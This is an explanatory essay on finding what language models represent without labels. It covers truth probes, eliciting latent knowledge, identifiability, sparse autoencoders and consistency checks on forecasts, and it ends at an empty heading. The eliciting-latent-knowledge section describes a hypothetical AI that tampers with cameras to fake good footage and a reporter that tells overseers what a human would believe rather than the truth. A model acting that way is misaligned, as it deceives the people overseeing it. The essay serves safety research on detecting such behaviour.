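# Using assumed structure instead of labels to find what AI models represent

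## What does it mean to find something inside a model without labels?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, use those numbers to work out what a model represents, such as which language a passage is in or whether a statement is true. They call such a property latent when the model represents it internally but does not necessarily show it in its output.

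Researchers usually find a latent property by labeling examples as having it or lacking it, then training a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the model's internal numbers. Without labels, a researcher can instead assume that the target has a certain structure, for example that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and search the model for whatever fits. This structural assumption, also called a prior or a constraint, takes the place of labels. Such methods matter most for questions where nobody has the correct answers (the ground truth), but that is also where their results are hardest to check.

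### Activations and directions

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones the previous layer produced, and the vector of numbers it computes for a given input is its activation. A language model computes such a vector, usually with thousands of entries, at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), so reading an activation first requires choosing a layer and a token. Anthropic's plain-language account *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the human brain, which also carries information that is hard to decode.

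Early work looked for individual neurons (single entries of the activation vector) that stood for something recognisable. As Marks and Tegmark explain in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a feature may instead correspond to a direction, a weighted combination of many entries. For an activation x and a list of weights θ of the same length, θ·x is the number you get by multiplying each entry of x by its matching weight and adding the products. If a model represents truth along the direction θ, this number is high for true statements and low for false ones.

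### How a supervised probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers. Researchers can put a probe at every layer without changing the network, because the probe has its own weights and trains separately. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output.

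The simplest way to train a probe on true and false statements is to subtract the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation had only two entries. Two true statements, "The city of Lyon is in France" and "The city of Osaka is in Japan", give (3, 1) and (5, 3). Two false ones, "The city of Lyon is in Peru" and "The city of Osaka is in Kenya", give (1, 2) and (1, 4). The true average is (4, 2) and the false average is (1, 3), so the difference is the direction θ = (3, −1). To classify a new statement with activation (4, 3), subtract the overall average, (2.5, 2.5), which leaves (1.5, 0.5). Then multiply each entry by the matching entry of θ and add the results, which gives 3 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 4. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns this score into a number between 0 and 1, here about 0.98, so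 the probe classifies the statement as true.

Marks and Tegmark did this with real activations. They wrote statements from templates and ran them through Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, they recorded the activation at layer 15 over the punctuation mark that ends each statement. They trained probes on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and the reverse), and in the two larger models these probes also sorted true from false translations of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, although the two kinds of statement have little in common. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more refined probe that uses layer 12 of the small model Llama-3-8B and classifies unseen statements with 94% accuracy.

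A high score shows that the information is present in a form that a linear classifier can use, but not that the model learned to represent it or uses it. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained digit-recognising network already cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Marks and Tegmark therefore also intervened on the model's activations. They added a probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's output shifted, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model classified false statements as true as confidently as it did true statements. With city statements and their negations as training data, the difference of averages scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Logistic regression, which adjusts its weights to separate the labelled examples as well as possible, scored 0.33, even though the two probes classified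 about equally well. Probes trained on the same labels can therefore have nearly the same accuracy but quite different directions.

Researchers now use truth probes to compare what a model writes with what it represents. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. The model stayed in character, but the probe scores for falsehoods the figure would have believed moved only 0.05 towards "true", on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the role-play is shallow. They concede that their probes may track something related to belief rather than belief itself, such as a statement's coherence or how likely it is to appear in text.

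### The labelling problem

That concession applies to every supervised probe, because a label records what a person believed when marking the example. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A person with a map would label it false. A model whose training text never mentioned Bissau may not represent the sentence as true or false, but training still fits the probe to return "false" for that activation. They argue that the probe's output can therefore reflect the researchers' labelling choices instead of the model's knowledge. Labels with only two values make this problem worse. In their experiments, two-valued probes confidently classified statements about invented things as true or false, when "neither" would have been a sensible answer.

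Even where the model does have the relevant knowledge, several properties fit the labels equally well. "The city of Lyon is in France" is true, but it is also commonly believed, believed by the labeller, and probable as text. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) relays an objection by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann that a probe may detect any property that correlates with truth in the data, including being commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark accept that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot rule this out. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) goes a little further, arguing that truth probes probably capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact, since language models learn largely by imitating human text.

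To test which of two properties a probe detects, we can use examples where the properties differ. Marks and Tegmark did this for truth and likelihood. The most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Across their negated Spanish translations, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.89. Probes they trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on this kind of data, so the truth probes cannot be detecting likelihood alone. Separating truth from common belief in the same way requires statements that most people get wrong, and someone who knows the right answers to label them. That is possible for old misconceptions, but not for errors that everybody still shares.

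A probe trained on human labels can still track something other than human judgement, however. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports on probes that were trained on outside true-or-false datasets and then applied to the model's activations for its own answers. The probes seemed to track the model's judgement at the time of answering, which sometimes differed from the correct answer, and their readings predicted when the model would take an answer back. The human labels had apparently helped the probes find a distinction the model already represented. A researcher cannot tell from the score on the labelled data whether this has happened in a given case.

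There are no reliable labels for questions beyond human ability. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that the usual ways of training a model are also limited by human judgment. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to produce text people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. The answers the model gives are then as suspect as the labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, expect the problem to get worse as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable. One response is to train on easy questions, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

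### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined that hope in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which gave the problem its name. They imagine an AI system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. A predictor inside it takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, since the tampering determines what the footage shows. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report facts of this kind.

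The first thing to try is to attach a question-answering part, the reporter, to the predictor and train it on scenes that people fully understand. Two very different reporters would pass this training with perfect marks:

- A *direct translator* looks up the answer in the predictor's own representation. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and answers accordingly.
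- A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

A direct translator reports what is true, as far as the predictor represents it, while a human simulator reports what a human would think. Their answers are identical on scenes that people understand, so nothing in the training favours the direct translator, which is the honest one. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces them.

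Better labels narrow the gap but don't close it. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a person plan the tampering and label the outcome, since the planner knows about tricks an onlooker would miss. But a reporter could also match those labels by simulating an onlooker who checks for every trick a human could devise. That reporter would still give the wrong answer if the system exploited physics that no human understands.

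So they turn to properties other than agreement with labels. A penalty on complexity can favor a direct translator, which needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that mapping may grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the penalty favors the human simulator. They also find counterexamples to their other penalties, though they consider some of these counterexamples far from conclusive. By their strict standard, a strategy fails if any conceivable predictor defeats it, and Christiano put the chance that some strategy meets this standard at perhaps 50%.

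A strategy that fails in the worst case can still work on actual models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could track either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output. On Bob's prompts, where these differ, the best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between untruthful and truthful contexts. This is good evidence that a probe can learn to track the correct answer instead of the model's output. However, the researchers had planted the errors themselves and had the right answers to score the probe.

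### The common recipe

Burns and colleagues went further and dropped the labels, relying instead on the logical structure of truth. Their method and related ones differ in many details, but all follow the same steps.

1. Choose inputs. For yes-no questions, Burns and colleagues complete each question once with "Yes" and once with "No". The result is a contrast pair, two versions of one text that differ only in giving opposite answers. Other methods run on large amounts of ordinary text.
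2. Choose a representation: the activation at a certain layer and token, or the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs.
3. State a property that the target must have, and express it as a quantity to minimise or maximise.
4. Search for whatever satisfies the property best. Depending on the method, this may be a direction, a set of labels or a piece of text.
5. Interpret what the search has found. The search itself attaches no name to its result.

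This procedure still tends to use labels in small ways. A direction that separates true from false statements does not show which side is true, so Mallen and colleagues use a labelled validation set to choose the sign, while Burns and colleagues report the better of the two possible accuracies. Canavan and colleagues choose the layer where one of their methods performs best on a benchmark with known answers. Even this little supervision can make a method look better than it is. For example, if a random direction gets 30% of two-way questions right, flipping its sign raises that to 70%.

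The method depends most on the third step. Burns and colleagues expect few features other than truth to satisfy their consistency conditions. If many do, the search may return any of them. This is a question of identifiability, or whether the data and the assumptions leave only one solution, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Researchers also can't look up the right answer afterwards. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that they have no ground truth for whether a model suspects it is being tested, because its underlying beliefs are unobservable. Canavan and colleagues warn that when a task has no labels, a method may therefore fail without anyone noticing.

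The methods in the table differ mainly in the property they assume. Output consistency checks need only the model's answers, and the search for mutually predictable labels needs only its output probabilities. The other three use the model's activations.

| Method | Property assumed | Thing sought |
|---|---|---|
| Output consistency checks | Honest answers to related questions fit together | Answers that cannot all be right, as a sign of error or dishonesty |
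| Contrast-consistent search | The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and one of them is close to zero | A direction in activation space that separates true from false |
| Mutually predictable labels | Correct labels are logically consistent, and the model can predict each from the others | The correct labels for an unlabelled set of examples |
| Sparse autoencoders | A few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions suffice to rebuild each activation | The separate features that the model represents |
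| Natural language autoencoders | A text description can hold enough information to rebuild the activation | A readable account of what the activation encodes |

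## Can an assumption pick out one structure among many?

Statisticians have studied identifiability for decades. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the standard definition. A statistical model with parameters θ predicts a probability distribution P_θ for the data. The model is identifiable if different values of θ always give different distributions, so that P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ only when θ₁ = θ₂. Unlimited data would then determine θ uniquely.

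Their simplest example is a coin. If θ is the probability of heads, the share of heads over many flips reveals it. Now suppose the flips come from a computer program that draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. A better algorithm could not tell the two pairs apart, because both fit the flips equally well.

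Whether this matters depends on the question. The ratio is enough to determine how biased the coin is, but not to determine μ. Similarly, when searching a language model, it doesn't matter if two searches find the same features in a different order. But if one search returns truth and an equally good one returns common belief, the assumption isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Why rotations are a problem

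Imagine two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. This can be written as x = As, where x contains the two recordings, A is the matrix of weights, and s contains the two voices. The task is to recover A and s from x alone.

Suppose the sources are independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The recordings are then Gaussian too, and their covariance matrix AAᵀ describes their distribution completely. Let R be any rotation, so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Replacing A with AR leaves the covariance unchanged, because (AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. The corresponding sources are Rᵀs. For a rotation by 45 degrees, these are the blends (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2, which are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. More recordings therefore cannot help distinguish the two voices from these blends.

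The ambiguity disappears if the sources are not Gaussian. Let each source be +1 or −1 with equal probability, which keeps the mean at 0 and the variance at 1. When the sources agree, the first blend is ±√2 and the second is 0. When they differ, the first is 0 and the second is ±√2. The blends are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because one is zero exactly when the other is not. Requiring independence therefore rules out the 45-degree rotation. A 90-degree rotation is still allowed, but it only swaps the sources and flips the sign of one.

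Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for independent, non-Gaussian sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that these assumptions are enough to identify the sources, up to order and scale. If variables are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum with one term per variable, so its second derivative with respect to any two different variables must be zero. For Gaussian sources, the log-density has constant second derivatives, and every rotation meets this condition. For other sources, the second derivatives vary from point to point, and the condition can hold everywhere only if the transformation just reorders and rescales the sources. The sources can still be identified if one of them is Gaussian, but two Gaussian sources would make the rotation ambiguous again.

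### Nonlinear mixing

The proof requires each recording to be a weighted sum. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvarinen and Pajunen, 1999) showed that if x = f(s) for an arbitrary smooth, invertible function f, there are always infinitely many solutions. The result builds on a construction that Darmois published in 1952. People's heights and weights can illustrate it. If we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and percentile together determine weight, so the replacement loses no information.

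We have split the data into two independent components, but we could also have started with weight, or with the sum of height and weight, and taken percentiles within each value. Each starting point gives a different pair of independent components. Assuming that the true sources are non-Gaussian does not help, because we can stretch each component to have any distribution we like.

More information can make the answer unique again. In a recording, for example, independent sources must also be independent across time, so we can't learn anything about one voice a second ago from the other voice now. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that this condition identifies the sources, up to order and a rescaling of each, if each source depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian. Other proofs use an extra observed variable, such as a time stamp or even a class label.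 *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses no extra variable and instead assumes that the mixing is sparse, which roughly means that each source affects only some of the observations.

### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) carried this argument over to neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Many researchers then hoped to learn disentangled representations of images, in which each number stands for one factor, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello and colleagues proved that learning from images alone cannot guarantee a disentangled representation. For any two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, yet changing any one entry of z changes every entry of f(z). We can describe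 the same images as generated from either z or f(z). A representation that is disentangled under one description is entangled under the other, and the images alone don't determine which description is right.

The theorem is about arbitrary data, but real images may have more structure, and a method could succeed if its built-in biases happened to match it. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, six settings of each method's main hyperparameter (the strength of the penalty meant to encourage disentanglement), seven data sets and 50 random seeds. They knew the true factors behind the images, so they could score every model.

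On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. Runs with a good seed and a bad setting often scored higher than runs with a bad seed and a good setting. The penalties largely made the entries of the representation uncorrelated when the network samples it during training, which is what they directly enforced. But in the averaged version that researchers use, correlations generally rose as the penalty got stronger.

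It was also hard to pick out the good models among the 12,000 without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the scores. Settings that had scored best in one run matched or beat randomly chosen settings in 80.7% of trials when the data set and measure stayed the same, but in only 54.9% when both changed.

A more recent result is more encouraging. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish statistical identifiability, where every training run gives the same representation, from structural identifiability, where that representation matches the true factors. They prove that an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it) followed by ICA nearly recovers the true factors if they are independent and non-Gaussian, the process that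 turns them into images roughly preserves distances, and the autoencoder rebuilds its input perfectly.

This simple combination averaged 0.65 across four image data sets on a measure of how far each learned number reflects a single factor. The best specialised method averaged 0.59, and the autoencoder alone averaged 0.39. This fits the earlier theorem, which rules out success on arbitrary data but not on data that meet such conditions. But Nelson, Fumero and colleagues used the true factors to choose each method's settings, so the result does not show how to pick a good model without labels.

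### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder also assumes linear mixing. It approximates an activation x as Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's entries and the code z gives the amount of each entry to use. Instead of independence, it assumes that the code is m-sparse, meaning at most m of its numbers are nonzero. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains how this can rule out rotations. If most inputs use only one of two entries, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each of those inputs need two nonzero numbers instead of one.

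The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activation has dimensions, for example 4,096 entries for 768 dimensions. Even if we know D, the equation x = Dz then has infinitely many solutions. Whether only one of them is sparse depends on the spark of D, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of entries. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, state the classical result that if spark(D) > 2m, no activation has two different m-sparse codes. Suppose that z and z′ are both m-sparse and Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero numbers. If z and z′ were different, D would have a linearly dependent set of at most 2m entries, which contradicts spark(D) > 2m.

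A small example has three entries in the plane: e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1) and d = (e₁ + e₂)/√2. Any two are linearly independent, but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. One-sparse codes are therefore unique, since 3 > 2. The entries lie along different lines, so a nonzero point on one of those lines is a multiple of only that entry. Two-sparse codes are not always unique, since that would require a spark above 4. For example, the point (2, 1) has two exact two-entry codes, 2e₁ + e₂ and e₁ + √2d, so the point alone does not determine whether e₂ or d is present.

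In high dimensions the condition looks easy to meet. With 768 dimensions, a typical random dictionary has a spark of 769, and codes with 40 nonzero numbers only need a spark above 80. But learned dictionaries are not random, and computing the spark of a large one is generally infeasible. Sparse autoencoders also rebuild activations only approximately, so nearly dependent sets of entries are a problem too, because different codes can then give almost the same activation. Researchers therefore check stronger properties, such as whether D roughly preserves the length of every sparse code.

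The same dictionary can allow different codes for the same input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder (the part of the network that computes the code) has an equally accurate alternative that activates different entries on some inputs. So two researchers with the same list of features could disagree about which ones are present in a given sentence.

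In practice the dictionary is unknown as well, and a large spark is not enough to make it unique. An entry that never occurs in the data can point in any direction without affecting the reconstruction. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello add conditions on the data: different combinations of entries must occur, no two entries may always occur together, and the strengths must vary enough. If D also roughly preserves the lengths of the codes that occur, any two sparse autoencoders with low enough reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign.

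In a test on artificial data built from a known dictionary, matching entries from two training runs had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.61 for a standard sparse autoencoder and 0.999 for a modified version. Runs of the standard version also differ on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M, but there the same modifications made agreement slightly worse.

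The condition about entries occurring together matters especially for interpretation. Suppose a model has one direction for French and another for legal language, but in the data every French text is legal and every legal text is French. If the two features always have the same strength, the activations contain only multiples of the sum of the two directions. A single entry pointing along that sum reconstructs them perfectly and gives a sparser code than the two real features. If the strengths vary separately, the activations span the plane that contains both directions, but many other pairs of directions in that plane reconstruct them just as well. As Zhao points out, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such features. Adding French novels and English contracts to the data would help, but adding more French legal texts would not.

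### What language models have in common

The strongest positive results for language models concern the last activation before the output. Let f(x) be this activation for a text x, and let g(y) be the vector that the model stores for a possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). For any invertible matrix M, replacing f(x) with Mf(x) and g(y) with (M⁻¹)ᵀg(y) leaves every product f(x)·g(y) unchanged, so two models can make identical predictions with different activations. In 2021, Roeder and colleagues proved that the activations of two such models can differ in essentially no other way, if the activations have the same number of dimensions and the vectors are varied enough to span the whole space.

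If a linear probe finds a direction θ that separates true from false statements in one model's last activations, a corresponding direction separates them in every model with the same predictions, because θ·Mf(x) = (Mᵀθ)·f(x).

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different sizes and to vectors that do not span the space. The activations then match, up to a linear map, only in the part that affects the predictions. Within that part, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property is that a linear probe on a text's activation can predict how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" if someone added that question to the text.

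Other geometric patterns are less reliable. In many models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that another model with identical predictions may lack this pattern, because the parts of the vectors that do not affect predictions can point in any direction.

Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and models with nearly the same predictions can still have very different representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two such models. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, based on the scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. If two models' scores are close, their last activations must be similar too.

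Nelson, Fumero and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers. If two networks compute the same outputs and their remaining layers barely stretch or shrink distances, their inner activations nearly match after a rotation, reflection or shift. They also compared two copies of Pythia-160M from separate training runs. The average mismatch, as a fraction of the spread of the activations, was 0.219 after the best reordering of the entries, 0.150 after the best rotation and 0.131 after the best linear map. ICA, which they fitted without matching up the two models' activations, closed a quarter of the gap between reordering and rotation. The two models clearly share structure, but even the best linear map leaves a substantial mismatch.

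If these theorems hold approximately for real models, much of what a linear probe can read depends on what a model predicts and not on chance differences in training. But models with the same predictions may share directions for truth, common belief and likelihood, and the theorems do not help an unsupervised search choose among them or show which one it has found.

### Unique, used and correctly named

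When researchers report that they have found a feature, they may be making three claims that each need their own evidence: that their assumptions allow only one solution, that the model uses the feature, and that their name for it is accurate.

A mathematical proof can establish that an assumption picks out only one structure, and repeated training runs can refute this by producing different results. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello call agreement between runs a "bare minimum", because two different accounts of the same mechanism cannot both be correct. Some methods do not pick out a unique structure. Researchers have proved, for example, that many features other than truth satisfy the conditions of contrast-consistent search. Even when a structure is unique, finding it does not necessarily teach us much about the model. The direction along which activations vary most is usually unique up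 to sign, but we can compute it without examining what the model does with it.

To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene, either by removing the feature to see whether a behaviour disappears or by adding it to see whether the behaviour appears. Zhao cautions that either change may produce activations that the model would never compute by itself, and that another part of the model may compensate for a missing feature. Marks and Tegmark's comparison of two truth probes shows why the test is still necessary. The probes classified about equally well, but one shifted the model's output far more than the other.

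A feature's name can be wrong even if the feature is unique and the model uses it. A direction that makes a model more likely to call statements true may still represent common belief rather than truth. Zhao recommends checking counterexamples as well as the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. Here the counterexamples are false statements that many people believe, and identifying them again requires someone who knows the right answers.

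## What can a consistency check prove about answers nobody can grade?

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody knows the right numbers, but a team must get through the group stage to win the tournament, so the second number should be at least as high as the first. At least one of them is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this reasoning into a general test. The tester picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are, and looks for cases where the model's answers violate that relation. Contrast-consistent search imposes such a relation on activations, but this test needs only the model's outputs.

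The most common relations come from probability theory. In the table, P(A) is the probability that the model states for an event A.

| Relation | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.6 for rain requires 0.4 for no rain |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | "Will it rain?" and "Will there be rain?" |
| Monotonicity | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | Winning the World Cup and getting through the group stage |
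| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | With 0.7 and 0.6, both together must get between 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.5 and 0.4 require 0.2 for both |

A consistency check is only as reliable as the relation it assumes. If a paraphrase slightly changes the meaning of a question, different answers may both be right, so Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand. In *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, Uceda-Sosa, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) asked a model whether an orthopedic pediatric surgeon is an infection control physician. It replied that such a surgeon might work in infection control, though not as a main field. They concede that this is technically correct but counted it as inconsistent because the model had answered dozens of similar questions with a plain "no".

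### How inconsistent probabilities lose money

The classic argument for consistency treats a probability as a price. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1.00 if it rains. Suppose the same forecaster gives no rain a probability of 0.5, and so would buy or sell, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1.00 if it doesn't rain. An opponent can then sell the forecaster both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one of them pays out, so the forecaster gets 1.00 back and loses 0.10 whether or not it rains. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the opponent would buy both tickets instead.

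Economists and philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution could produce the stated numbers. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem to test language models. Searching for the best Dutch book tests everything that probability theory requires of a given set of answers, including relations among many questions.

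The size of the sure loss also measures how inconsistent the numbers are. The loss grows with the size of the bets, so *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the total stake to 1. In the rain example, the opponent sells half a ticket of each kind and makes a sure profit of 0.05. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit always equals the distance to the nearest consistent forecast, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. Here that forecast is 0.55 for rain and 0.45 for no rain, each 0.05 away from the original number.

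### Why consistency does not establish truth

Suppose a forecaster in a rainy city gives rain a probability of 0 every day and no rain a probability of 1. These probabilities always add up to 1, and no opponent can construct a Dutch book against the forecaster, but the forecast is completely wrong whenever it rains. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%.

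A consistency check cannot rule out such forecasters because it can only reject answers that fit no possible world. With 20 unrelated yes-no questions and their negations, there are 2²⁰ consistent sets of answers, more than a million, and only one of them is right. Consistency therefore does not identify the truth, in the previous section's sense of "identify". The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about would also pass the check, as long as the person it simulates has consistent beliefs.

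An inconsistency, by contrast, proves that there is an error but doesn't show where it is. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a model puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and by at least 5% at 0.50. Anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so the first probability can't be lower than the second. The smallest correction sets both to 0.45. This improves both forecasts if the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, but if they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

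Even then, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. Moving to the consistent forecast nearest in squared distance always reduces the total, because the true probabilities are consistent and the consistent forecasts form a convex set. So correcting an inconsistency this way reduces the total error across all the related questions, but not necessarily the error on the one question you may care about.

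### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess engines play far better than people, so nobody can reliably grade their rating of a single position. But the rules of chess make some positions equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested the engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In three tests of 400,000 positions each, they swapped the two sides' positions, played the only legal move, or played the engine's recommended move. They also rotated or reflected 200,000 artificial boards without pawns, where direction makes no difference.

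Leela's ratings that should have matched differed by more than 0.25 on 0.6% of the rotated or reflected boards, after 0.2% of the recommended moves, and in 0.01% of the swapped positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. After that move, its estimate of Black's chance fell to 0%.

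Searching eight times as many positions before each rating reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved boards to make the ratings disagree found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling. Finding no failures on random inputs therefore gives limited reassurance about untested inputs.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 1, but they missed that total by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (a strong violation) in 53% of cases for GPT-3.5-turbo and 11% for GPT-4. On a harder check that compared P(A given B) with P(B given A), GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5-turbo, with strong violations in 59% of cases compared with 69%. Randomness in the models' answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrased questions.

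In the legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects and for altered versions of them with more or less serious criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail to the original suspect but changed its decision when the record was more serious. That failure rate is much lower than in forecasting, but it is little evidence that the decisions were right, because a model that refused bail to everyone would have had no failures.

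### Do more consistent models make better forecasts?

Consistency could still be useful evidence if it correlates with accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this by checking forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, against ten logical relations. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

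On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 or 0.85, depending on the measure of inconsistency. On questions generated from news articles, it was 0.49 or 0.66. Consistency on conditional probabilities predicted Brier scores best, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets under the betting measure. Negation was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where forecasters that were more consistent on negation tended to be less accurate. General ability probably explains part of the pattern, since error rates on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, also correlated with Brier scores (0.55 and 0.38).

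Andrews and Sarkar repeated the comparison with fifteen more recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude 5 and Gemini 3.5. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related events about the next day's return. The sure profit per unit of stake ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. This figure may be inflated because several of the models had training data from after the test dates, and a model that had memorized the outcome would be both accurate and consistent.

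Both studies compare whole models, so they suggest that more consistent models tend to be more accurate, but not which of a model's answers to trust. The measure can also be computed when no outcome is available. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns two, five and ten years ahead and found sure profits of 0.007 to 0.008, several times higher than for the next day.

The prompt also affects the result. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions into one prompt, the inconsistency of GPT-OSS-120B almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's gut feeling was around 70%, could raise the inconsistency tenfold. A model that sees all the related questions can make its answers consistent without forecasting any better, so asking them in separate sessions is a stricter test.

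### What happens when consistency becomes the goal?

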